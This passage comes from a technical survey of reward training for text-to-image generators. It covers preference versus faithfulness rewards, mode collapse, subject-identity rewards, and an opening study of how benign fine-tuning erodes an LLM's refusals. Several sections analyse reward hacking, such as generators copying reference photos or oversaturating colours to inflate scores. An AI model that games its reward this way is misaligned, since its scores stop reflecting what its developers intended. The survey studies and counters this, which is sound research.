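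These gradient methods all rely on a first-order approximation, which can fail badly when a model already does well on the objective at risk. Suppose a safety score depends on one weight as $1 - 50y^2$, and training has brought $y$ to 0, where the score is highest. The gradient there is zero, so its cosine with any other gradient is undefined and projection removes nothing. But an update that moves $y$ by 0.1 still halves the score, and if the score curved more sharply, a smaller change in $y$ would do the same damage.

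Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the role of gradient conflict in language models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it trained further to refuse harmful requests, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The original answered 6.2% of the harmful test requests, and the other two answered none. They then trained each model on 100 harmless instruction examples. They chose these either at random or by using two existing gradient-based ranking methods to pick the 100 that conflicted least with safety. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered after this training.

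| Starting model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but in the sixth they did more harm than random ones. In every case, more than half of the harmful requests got through. Gradient conflict affected how much safety the models lost, but screening the training examples for it fell far short of preventing the loss. Conflict may still have contributed to the remaining loss, since even the lowest-ranked examples may have conflicted somewhat with safety, and each figure averages only two training runs.

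Guo and colleagues explain this by curvature. Training on harmless data made the final layer's safety behaviour about 11 times more sensitive to changes in its most sensitive direction, compared with 1.2 times for a science question task. Refusal apparently depends on a few directions in the last layers, and almost any training disturbs them. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of its original tendency to refuse. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero.

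The percentages come from language models under supervised training, so they are weak evidence about image generators. The mathematical point still applies, though, so a cosine near zero, or even a positive one, does not guarantee that an update is safe for an objective the model has already mastered. The developer has to test the updated model on that objective and compare it with the base model.

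## Human preference against prompt faithfulness

Experiments have mostly found that training a generator on people's choices is not enough to make it follow prompts, even though someone who asks for four cups usually wants to see four cups. Faithfulness tends to stay flat or fall when the generator is rewarded for matching human preferences. Rewarding faithfulness instead tends to make images plainer.

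### One generator, four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compared different rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. This open model produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, instead of by removing noise. One run used HPS, a preference scorer, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and the last combined HPS with the detector.

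Each single reward mainly improved its own kind of score. The HPS run raised preference and aesthetic scores but lowered detector and ORM scores, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The detector and ORM runs matched prompts better but did worse on preference, aesthetics and technical quality. The combined run made steadier, more moderate gains. HPS training produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, which adding the detector did not fix, while the detector and ORM runs produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects.

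All four runs also produced the same kind of artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether scorers give lower scores to images with such artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and human judges had found one clean and the other flawed. A scorer earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

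| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 0.53 is indistinguishable from guessing, and the aesthetic scorer favoured the flawed image more often than not. The detector and ORM instead gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, though the detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed. Because tied images get equal advantages, training on such a reward pushes neither toward artifacts nor away from them.

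Hong and colleagues built the last scorer in the table, ArtifactReward, to fill this gap. It prompts a vision-language model with a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unintended artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay fixed, and a search improves only the wording of the question. The search starts from a one-line question and collects the images the model gets wrong. A language model then explains the errors and rewrites the question, and the search keeps the wordings that work best. About 200 labelled images are enough for the search. The final wording includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. ArtifactReward's lead in the table is unsurprising, since Hong and colleagues designed both the scorer and the test around the same kind of flaw.

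The WISE benchmark provides a more independent check. It uses GPT-4o to grade images for prompts that need some general knowledge, such as a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The consistency grade measures how well an image shows what the prompt meant. The table covers the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
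|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

HPS training improved consistency in the small model and reduced it in the large one, which is consistent with the covariance rule. A weak generator produces many images that are both ugly and wrong, so selecting for beauty also selects for correctness. Once most images are decent, the more beautiful ones can be less correct. On the large model, training with HPS and the detector together gave better consistency and aesthetics than training with either alone, which would be hard to explain if the two objectives conflicted. Adding ArtifactReward then raised realism and left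 consistency unchanged, but it lowered the aesthetics grade by 0.088. Exaggerated colour had probably raised GPT-4o's earlier aesthetics grades.

### Faithfulness scorers and rich images

A loss of beauty under a faithfulness reward may come from the scorer itself. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers in the style of CLIP mark images down for containing detail. They split the information in an image $v$ into a part it shares with the prompt $t$ and a remainder, $I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)$, and approximate the CLIP score as

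$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}.$$

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information. A plain image that expresses 8 of them and adds 2 that are not in the prompt scores $8/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.80$. A richer image that expresses 9 and adds 11 scores only $9/\sqrt{10 \times 20} = 0.64$, although it follows the prompt more closely. The formula is a heuristic, since a cosine between two embeddings is not literally a ratio of information quantities, but it gives a prediction that Ba and colleagues could test.

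They had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones and generated images from both. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, the expanded prompts raised the aesthetic score from 6.56 to 6.78 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. This fits the prediction, though some of the drop may reflect real errors. An expanded prompt adds things the user never mentioned, and whether an addition is an improvement or an error depends on what the user wanted.

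Ba and colleagues addressed this by capping the score. Their labels for ordinary images use $\min(\text{CLIP}/\theta,\,1)$, so once an image's CLIP score reaches the threshold $\theta$, extra detail doesn't lower the label unless it brings the score below $\theta$. Images from expanded prompts get the full label of 1. They fine-tuned CLIP to reproduce these labels and called the result the ICT score, for "image-contained text". They also trained a second scorer, HP, that uses only the image.

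They then trained the same generator with several scorers as rewards, backpropagating each score through the denoising steps. Before this training, the generator scored 0.69 on GenEval. Training on plain CLIP lowered the score to 0.13, training on ICT raised it to 0.71, and training on PickScore lowered it to 0.66, mostly because of wrong colours. HPS v2 and ImageReward left it at 0.69 and 0.70. A preference reward doesn't always reduce faithfulness, at least on GenEval's short object prompts. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and chose the HP-trained model's images over the base model's 71% of the time.

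Ba and colleagues also report that their scorers predict preferences about 10 percentage points better than PickScore. This is less convincing, because the advantage comes from pairs in which one image was generated from an expanded prompt. The researchers had labelled that image the better one by rule, and the new scorers learned to pick it every time. On pairs that people had voted on, their combined scorer was right 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

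### Preference mode collapse

A preference reward can also make a generator's images more alike. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse, in which the generator converges on a narrow range of images that score well. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, with HPS v2.1 as the reward for 300 steps using each of two related methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO.

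They measured variety with 3,200 prompts that request particular faces, painting styles, numbers of objects or tones:

- Face similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of generated faces, so a lower value means more variety.
- Style coverage compares generated images with a collection of real paintings. It estimates how much of the collection turns up as the closest match to some generated image, relative to the same figure for a sample of real paintings.
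- Layout variety is 1 minus the average overlap between object positions in images of the same prompt.
- Tonal variety adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

| Training | HPS | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO on HPS | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
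| Flow-GRPO on HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS + CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align on HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Both GRPO runs trained on HPS alone lost about 0.14 on GenEval and became less varied on every measure. The two losses overlap, because a model that responds to a prompt for a black-and-white photograph with its usual bright, glossy picture fails both to vary its output and to follow the prompt. Twenty evaluators also found the base model more faithful to the requested tones, choosing it as the best in 26.7% of cases and Flow-GRPO in 7.7%.

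The last row of the table is Chen and colleagues' own method, D²-Align. They had noticed that HPS overrates glossy images and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt brings the score down. D²-Align learns a correction of this kind as a vector $b$ instead of a word. If $e$ is the scorer's embedding of the prompt, the method forms $e_+$ and $e_-$ by adding and subtracting $b$ and normalising, and then scores the image against

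$$\tilde e = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad \omega = 1.5.$$

It first learns $b$ by maximizing the corrected score of images from the frozen base model. It then freezes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps. Learning $b$ on the base model's images probably moves the scorer's target toward what the base model already produces, which would weaken the push away from such images when the generator is trained.

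D²-Align reached the same HPS and GenEval scores as Flow-GRPO trained on HPS plus CLIPScore, but its style coverage was almost twice as high. The extra variety therefore did not come from a lower reward. These matching scores make the comparison fairer, since one method trained for 20 steps and the other for 300. Between the two Flow-GRPO rows in the table, adding a CLIP reward recovered most of the lost faithfulness and all of the lost variety in faces, but only part of the lost variety in styles, layouts and tones.

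### Rewarding both

A CLIP reward is a crude way to protect faithfulness. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead had a vision model answer a checklist of yes/no questions, and recorded which questions depend on others. If the image contains no dog, the question about the dog's colour counts as "no" without the model being asked. This stops an image from earning credit for a brown object that isn't a dog. The vision model they chose matched a human annotator's answers on 91.9% of 1,810 questions.

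The first experiments used one reward at a time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 1,000 steps of training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but cut faithfulness by about 14%, even though the votes behind HPSv3 covered faithfulness as well as beauty. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 8% without improving either preference score.

On FLUX.1-dev, they also combined the checklist with PickScore:

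| Reward | Change in faithfulness | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore only | −1.1% | rose |
| Checklist only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both | +10.5% | +3.5% |

Training with both rewards raised faithfulness more than training with the checklist alone, over the same number of steps. The model could evidently still improve on both human preference and faithfulness, so the losses in the single-reward runs did not reflect a real trade-off.

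Later in 2026, Ban and colleagues applied the combination to two stronger models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. They trained with DiffusionNFT on 10,000 prompts from Arena users and compared each result with its frozen base model on 1,000 further prompts. The judge was Gemini-3.5-flash, a Google model, which saw each pair of images twice, in both orders. A model scored 1 for winning both times, ½ for a split and 0 for losing both times, so an average of 0.5 means parity with the base model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the same images again. These are the results with the preference reward trained on Arena votes:

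| Reward | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram-4, Gemini | Ideogram-4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | 0.367 | – | – |
| Both | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.579 |
| Both + constraint on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.553 | 0.623 |
| The same + veto | 0.635 | 0.567 | – | – |
| Average of the last two models | 0.660 | 0.572 | – | – |

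Training FLUX.2-dev only on preference data from five million votes barely improved it. Its win rate on the judge's faithfulness criterion fell below one half and kept falling during training, while its aesthetics held up. The model trained only for faithfulness did even worse, and its images lost detail and left out requested styles and scenery. A recipe published with DiffusionNFT, which combines two older preference scorers with CLIPScore and rewards for objects and lettering, won only 29.0% of the comparisons judged by Gemini.

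Ideogram-4 started from a higher level and was easier to damage. Training harmed the lettering it is known for, so all the Ideogram-4 runs included an additional reward for legible text. Even so, preference-only training won just 26.6% of comparisons. Of the two judges, Gemini rated the model trained on both rewards well below the base model, while GPT-5.4 rated it above.

More votes improved the preference reward. With the constraint reward included, FLUX.2-dev's win rate was 0.537 when the preference reward was trained on 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set of more than 5 million. The total increase of 0.105 is about twice what the constraint reward added.

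### The constraint reward and its gate

A faithfulness reward based on a checklist of requested items does not penalise a generator for adding other objects. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model trained on preference and faithfulness drew the steam but also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The reward may even encourage such additions, because an extra object can make a requested concept easier for the vision model to recognise.

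Ban and colleagues therefore added a constraint reward, based on a second checklist about what the image should not contain. The questions include whether the background is plain and whether the image is free of prominent objects the prompt did not request. The reward is again the share of "yes" answers.

Applied everywhere, this reward removed harmless background detail and left some pictures on a flat white field. The remedy was a gate. Before training, a language model labelled each prompt as strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, and "cat in red moccasins" is open. Of the 10,000 training prompts, 3,140 were strict. The total reward for an image is

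$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}},$$

where $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others, and each $z$ is a reward after separate standardisation, which puts the three on a common scale. With the gate, FLUX.2-dev's win rate was 0.642, against 0.605 without it. With PickScore as the preference reward the gap was wider, 0.581 against 0.520.

The language model's labels are imperfect. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model on 77.8% of them, or 89.5% when counting only whether a prompt was strict or not. They disagreed with 20 of the model's 120 strict labels. For those 20 prompts, the gate would penalise additions that the user might have welcomed.

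It is unclear how much the constraint itself adds. With Gemini as the judge, it raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points according to the paper's results table, but by 7.1 according to the text. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it made almost no difference on FLUX.2-dev (0.557 against 0.561). On Ideogram-4, results improved under both judges.

### The veto

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of their best FLUX.2-dev model and found that it repeatedly added unrequested, garbled lettering and turned requested illustration styles into photorealism. They wrote a detector question for each fault. The lettering detector uses one image, while the photorealism detector compares the image with the frozen base model's image for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to judge from a single image. A second gate switches a detector off when it doesn't apply, for example when the user requested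 a photograph.

The detectors act only on the preference reward. If $v = 1$ when an applicable detector finds a fault and $v = 0$ otherwise, the preference reward becomes

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0).$$

A faulty image loses any positive preference reward but keeps any negative one. An image that passes the check gets no bonus.

An alternative is to add the detector's result to the total as another reward. To see how the two methods differ, suppose four images generated from one prompt have standardised preference rewards of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the detector finds garbled lettering in the first. The added reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, standardised over the four images. The table gives each image's reward relative to the group's mean, which determines whether training makes the image more or less likely.

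| Image | Preference alone | With the veto | With an added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, garbled lettering | 1.34 | 0.34 | −0.39 |
| Fairly attractive, clean | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Rather dull, clean | −0.45 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Dull, clean | −1.34 | −1.01 | −0.76 |

The added reward discourages the garbled image more strongly, but it also makes the rather dull third image more likely because that image is clean. A generator can earn this reward without improving, for instance by avoiding lettering altogether. With the veto, the third image remains below average, but the garbled image is still slightly above average, so training encourages it a little. This weakness matters less in a large group with many good clean images.

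With the Arena reward, the veto gave a win rate of 0.635 and the added reward 0.526. With PickScore, the figures were 0.571 and 0.419. The model trained without detectors had reached 0.642, so adding the detectors as a reward did serious harm, which the veto avoided, but the experiment doesn't show that the veto improved overall quality. The veto's benefit was that more of the model's wins came from clean lettering (9%, against 3% for the model without detectors) and faithfulness (16% against 9%). The gate on the detectors raised the win rate from 0.559 to 0.635 with the Arena reward but made no difference with PickScore.

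### Averaging the two runs

The models with and without the veto had similar win rates but failed on partly different prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the model with the veto clearly lost to the base model on 234, and the model without it clearly lost on 204. Both clearly lost on 92 prompts, compared with about 48 expected if their failures were unrelated. This suggests the two models share some weaknesses, though most of each model's clear losses were on prompts where the other did not clearly lose.

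Ban and colleagues combined the models by averaging their weights. They had trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each, which leaves an original weight matrix unchanged and adds a correction

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with a shared inner dimension $r$, here 64, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The combined model uses $\tfrac12 \Delta W_1 + \tfrac12 \Delta W_2$. To get exactly this average, they stacked $A_1$ on top of $A_2$, placed $\tfrac12 B_1$ beside $\tfrac12 B_2$, and doubled both $r$ and $\alpha$. Averaging the $A$s and the $B$s separately would give

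$$\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2),$$

apart from the constant. This contains two products that neither run trained, and it gives each run's own correction only half the intended weight. They used this rougher version for the PickScore models, and it still worked.

The averaged model's win rate was 0.660. Averaging models from a single run can also help, because it smooths out random variation late in training. Ban and colleagues therefore also averaged two checkpoints of the veto run, which gave a win rate of 0.644. With PickScore, averaging across the two recipes gave 0.626 and averaging within one run gave 0.561. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining models trained on different rewards.

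### Votes on the live leaderboard

The strongest evidence comes from Arena's public leaderboard, where Ban and colleagues entered their models and users voted blind. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1132.8 to 1190.3 with the gated constraint and to 1202.1 after averaging. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the base model. The uncertainties are about 14 points for the base model and 13 for the final one, so the total gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the last 12 points, from averaging, are within the margin of error. Ideogram-4 gained 19.5 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and is much less certain.

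Users never compared the preference-only and faithfulness-only models in this way, so the ranking of the recipes depends on the two model judges. It also depends on a single random seed. The published confidence intervals, about ±0.025 around each FLUX.2-dev win rate, account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. A second run with the same settings might differ by more than the 0.018 gain from averaging.

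Ban and colleagues also saved five checkpoints from each run and reported the best one, which they chose using the same 1,000 prompts as for the reported results. If the five were equally good and their errors independent, this selection would inflate the best score by about 0.015. That is too little to explain the gap between preference alone and both rewards, or between the veto and the added reward. The same selection applied to every run, so it biases comparisons between runs less than comparisons with the base model.

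On 791 prompts from another benchmark, which played no part in the selection, the win rates were 0.527 for preference only, 0.336 for faithfulness only, 0.556 for both, 0.563 with the gated constraint and 0.601 after averaging. With the added detector reward, the win rate was again below parity, at 0.467. The constraint added almost nothing to the other two rewards on these prompts, while averaging helped more than it had on Arena's own prompts. Ban and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's prompts are simpler, so constraints have less opportunity to help.

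Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard and supplied the votes, training prompts and test prompts. Blind voting limits how much this could bias the scores, but the reward was trained on votes from the same public that later judged the models, so the gain may be smaller with other users. The leaderboard is also a poor measure of faithfulness. When *Arena-T2I Hard* tested eleven commercial systems on long, demanding prompts, the model ranked 29th by Arena's voters came fourth for faithfulness, and the one ranked 15th came tenth. The 69-point gain shows that people liked the new FLUX.2-dev better, but the score could have risen even if the model followed prompts no more closely than before.

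## Subject identity against prompt following

No prompt can describe a particular dog well enough for a generator to draw it, so the user adds a reference photograph. The generator then has to place the subject, which could also be a person or product, in a new scene described in the prompt. It should keep the subject recognisable while changing whatever the prompt asks for, which may include pose, clothing and lighting as well as the background.

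Generators struggled to preserve a subject's identity while following the prompt before anyone trained them on rewards for doing both. *OneActor* (2024) compared several earlier methods, including DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of one subject. DreamBooth preserved the subject's identity best but followed the prompt worst.

### Copying the reference

Training on an identity reward can make this worse, because a copy of the reference photograph gets the highest score whatever the prompt. Suppose the photograph shows a dog asleep on a sofa and the prompt asks for the dog leaping into a lake. A convincing picture shows wet fur, a new angle and different light, so its identity score might be 0.7, while a copy of the photograph scores 1.0. Both pictures show the same dog, so copying is a form of reward hacking that raises the score without improving what it is meant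 to measure. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) reports nearly perfect identity scores for outputs that reproduce large parts of the reference, and advises reading such scores alongside a measure of instruction following.

Comparing whole images makes the fault worse. *PSR* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows two pictures of a bag where the less similar bag scored higher because its background matched the reference. Cropping or segmenting the subject before the comparison removes this error, but it does not stop a generator from copying the subject's pose and viewpoint.

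A second photograph of the same subject gives a better test. *FlashFace* (2024) held back a target photograph of each person and subtracted the generated face's similarity to the target from its similarity to the reference. If two photographs of a woman have a similarity of 0.6, a pasted copy of the reference gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, while a fresh likeness that resembles both equally gets 0. *AnyPhoto* (2026) uses similarity to the second photograph as its main identity score, and *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) compares each output with several photographs of the person. The target photograph also shows that the two objectives are compatible, since it depicts the right person in the requested scene. It would still lose to a copy on similarity to the reference. (Video has the same problem: *AnyID* (2026) attributes a rival model's top subject-consistency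 score to copy-paste.)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DivRL*, trained FLUX.1 Kontext, an open model that accepts reference images, with identity as the only reward. The reward was the share of matching points on the subject that look alike in the reference and the output. DINO similarity, an identity score from a general image encoder, rose from 0.594 to 0.670. The overlap between the two layouts also rose, from 0.694 to 0.757, so the outputs repeated more of the reference's composition. CLIPScore hardly moved (0.283 to 0.278). It compares the image with the prompt, so it can't detect a copied pose when the prompt doesn't mention the pose.

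Their remedy rewards identity only up to a threshold. The reward is a measure $D$ of how much the subject's structure differs from the reference, minus $5\,(0.5 - V)^2$ whenever the identity score $V$ is below 0.5. An image with $V = 0.3$ loses 0.2, but raising $V$ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds nothing, so copying the reference closely no longer increases the reward. The trained model kept the base model's identity score (0.600 on DINO) and became slightly more varied, but its CLIPScore was 0.279, still a little below the base model's.

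### The pilot with fixed weights

*From Competition to Synergy* describes a larger loss. It trained UNO, a subject-driven generator built on FLUX.1-dev, using GRPO with one reward for identity and another for following the prompt. The identity reward was DINO similarity with backgrounds removed by segmentation. The prompt reward was the preference scorer HPSv3, which also responds to beauty. Training used a fixed weighted sum of each image's two advantages, with no KL penalty.

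With equal weights, DINO similarity on the DreamBench test rose from 0.760 to 0.861, but HPSv3 fell from 7.87 to 4.12 and CLIPScore from 0.304 to 0.235. When the prompt was for a cat in a police outfit, the outfit largely stopped affecting the image. Raising the prompt weight to 1.5 brought HPSv3 back to 7.56 and CLIPScore to 0.298, while DINO similarity ended at 0.801. This change lost about 60% of the identity gain and reversed most of the drop in prompt following. The paper describes the second run as compromising identity, but its DINO similarity is still higher than the base model's.

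Standardising both advantages and weighting them equally evidently did not give them equal influence. This may be because copying the reference raises the identity reward on every prompt, so the updates from different prompts reinforce one another, whereas following a prompt requires something different each time. The pilot didn't test this explanation. The problem also occurs outside GRPO. RPO, which trains on pairs of images as DPO does, reached 0.852 on DINO but only 4.47 on HPSv3.

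### Rewarding agreement

The paper's own method, Customized-GRPO, makes two changes to the weighted sum. It first adds a term that depends on whether the two advantages agree:

$$S = \tanh(A_{\text{id}}\,A_{\text{prompt}}).$$

The hyperbolic tangent squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. $S$ is positive when the advantages have the same sign and negative when they differ. The combined advantage is

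$$A = w_{\text{id}}A_{\text{id}} + w_{\text{prompt}}A_{\text{prompt}} \pm \alpha S,$$

with a plus sign if at least one advantage is positive and a minus sign if neither is. Without the minus sign, an image that failed on both counts would earn a bonus, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The table shows the effect with both weights at 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used in the main experiments.

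| Image | $A_{\text{id}}$ | $A_{\text{prompt}}$ | Weighted sum | With the tanh term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject, right scene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Copy of the reference | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.10 | −0.32 |
| Wrong subject, wrong scene | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.38 |
| Closer copy of the reference | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

The weighted sum alone slightly encourages the first copy, but with the added term the copy is clearly penalized. The last row shows the limit of the method. The magnitude of $\alpha S$ is at most 0.5, so an image whose identity score is far enough above its group's average is still encouraged even if it ignores the prompt.

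Replacing the tanh term with the larger of the two advantages raised DINO similarity to 0.884 and lowered HPSv3 to 6.26, as one would expect from a bonus for excelling at one objective. Using the smaller advantage instead gave a DINO similarity of 0.785 and an HPSv3 of 7.81.

### Prompt early, identity late

The other change varies the weights over the denoising steps. Early steps settle the layout, so Customized-GRPO gives the prompt more weight there and identity more weight in the later steps, which fill in detail. The two weights always add up to 1, and the prompt's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

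The paper prints the transition between these values as

$$w_{\text{prompt}}(t) = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\big(1 - \sigma(\lambda(t - t_c))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $t_c$ is the midpoint and $\lambda$ sets the steepness. The same passage has $t$ running down from $T$ (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). With a positive $\lambda$, the formula then goes the wrong way. At the start of the transition $t$ is above $t_c$, so $\sigma$ is near 1 and the prompt's weight drops to about 0.3. It climbs back to 0.7 as $t$ falls, and then drops abruptly to 0.3 for the final phase. The formula works if $t$ counts steps upward from the start of generation, and the paper's appendix does count this way: out of 25 steps, the prompt phase covers those before step 6, the transition runs from step 6 to step 21, and identity dominates from step 22. Anyone who keeps the downward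 count should replace $1 - \sigma$ with $\sigma$.

The schedule gives the same image different advantages at different steps. For example, the first copy in the table has advantages of 1.2 and −1.0. Its combined advantage is $0.3 \times 1.2 - 0.7 - 0.42 = -0.76$ in the early steps and $0.7 \times 1.2 - 0.3 - 0.42 = 0.12$ in the last steps. Training thus strongly discourages the steps that reproduced the reference's layout and mildly encourages those that rendered the subject's details.

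Reversing the schedule, with identity first and the prompt last, lowered DINO similarity to 0.613 and HPSv3 to 5.58, both far below the base model. However, the late steps also matter for the prompt. Lowering the prompt's weight from 1 to 0, instead of from 0.7 to 0.3, raised DINO similarity to 0.832 but reduced HPSv3 to 6.39.

### Results against plain GRPO

| Training | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
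|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UNO) | 0.760 | 0.835 | 0.304 | 7.87 |
| Plain GRPO, 1 : 1 | 0.861 | 0.912 | 0.235 | 4.12 |
| Plain GRPO, 1 : 1.5 | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.298 | 7.56 |
| Tanh term only | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.278 | 7.23 |
| Schedule only | 0.795 | 0.838 | 0.295 | 7.95 |
| Customized-GRPO (both) | 0.812 | 0.862 | 0.301 | 8.32 |

CLIP-I is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the reference image and the generated image. Customized-GRPO beats plain GRPO at 1:1.5 on all four scores, and both take roughly 80 hours to train on eight GPUs.

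The evidence for better prompt following is weaker than the HPSv3 column suggests, because HPSv3 was also the training reward. CLIPScore, which was not a training reward, ended slightly below the base model's. It is safer to conclude that the method improved identity while roughly preserving prompt following. The researchers also tested plain GRPO at only two fixed ratios, 1 : 1 and 1 : 1.5, but compared five values of $\alpha$ and five pairs of weight limits for their method on the same benchmark. Another fixed ratio might have closed part of the gap.

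Eight annotators compared 200 pairs of images from Customized-GRPO and the base model. They preferred Customized-GRPO on identity by 54% to 21% and on prompt following by 50% to 22%, with the rest tied. The question about prompt following also asked them to consider visual quality, so they could have chosen some images for their looks rather than their faithfulness to the prompt. The annotators did not compare Customized-GRPO with plain GRPO.

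### When the scorers change

The researchers also trained Customized-GRPO with different rewards, CLIP-I for identity and CLIPScore for the prompt. CLIP-I rose from 0.835 to 0.849, but CLIPScore fell from 0.304 to 0.213. This was lower than the CLIPScore from plain GRPO with equal weights, even though CLIPScore was now one of the rewards and both remedies were in place.

*From Competition to Synergy* attributes this result to the scores' poor agreement with human judgment. On 200 images rated by three annotators, CLIP-I had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the identity ratings, against 0.75 for segmented DINO. CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.51 with the prompt-following ratings, against 0.76 for HPSv3. But poor agreement cannot explain why a score fell when training was meant to raise it. The identity reward probably outweighed the prompt reward, partly because CLIP-I normally compares whole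 images, so copying the background also raises the score. This explanation is incomplete, since a run with unsegmented DINO and CLIPScore lowered all four scores, including identity.

The most encouraging run used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade both subject identity and prompt following. DINO similarity rose to 0.803, CLIP-I to 0.842, CLIPScore to 0.315 and HPSv3 to 8.17. None of these four scores was a training reward in this run, so this run is better evidence of a joint improvement than the headline result. It also suggests that much of the original conflict came from the scorers. Other vision-language models worked less well as graders. Training with GPT-4o lowered three of the four scores, and training with Qwen-VL-Max lowered all four.

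### Several people in one picture

With several reference people, a generator can also mix them up. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UMO*, address this with a reward that matches faces to references. A face-recognition network computes the similarity between each of the $M$ references and each of the $N$ faces in the output. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then pairs them so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The reward is

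$$R = \frac{1}{MN}\Big(\sum_{\text{matched}} e_{jk} - \sum_{\text{unmatched}} e_{jk}\Big),$$

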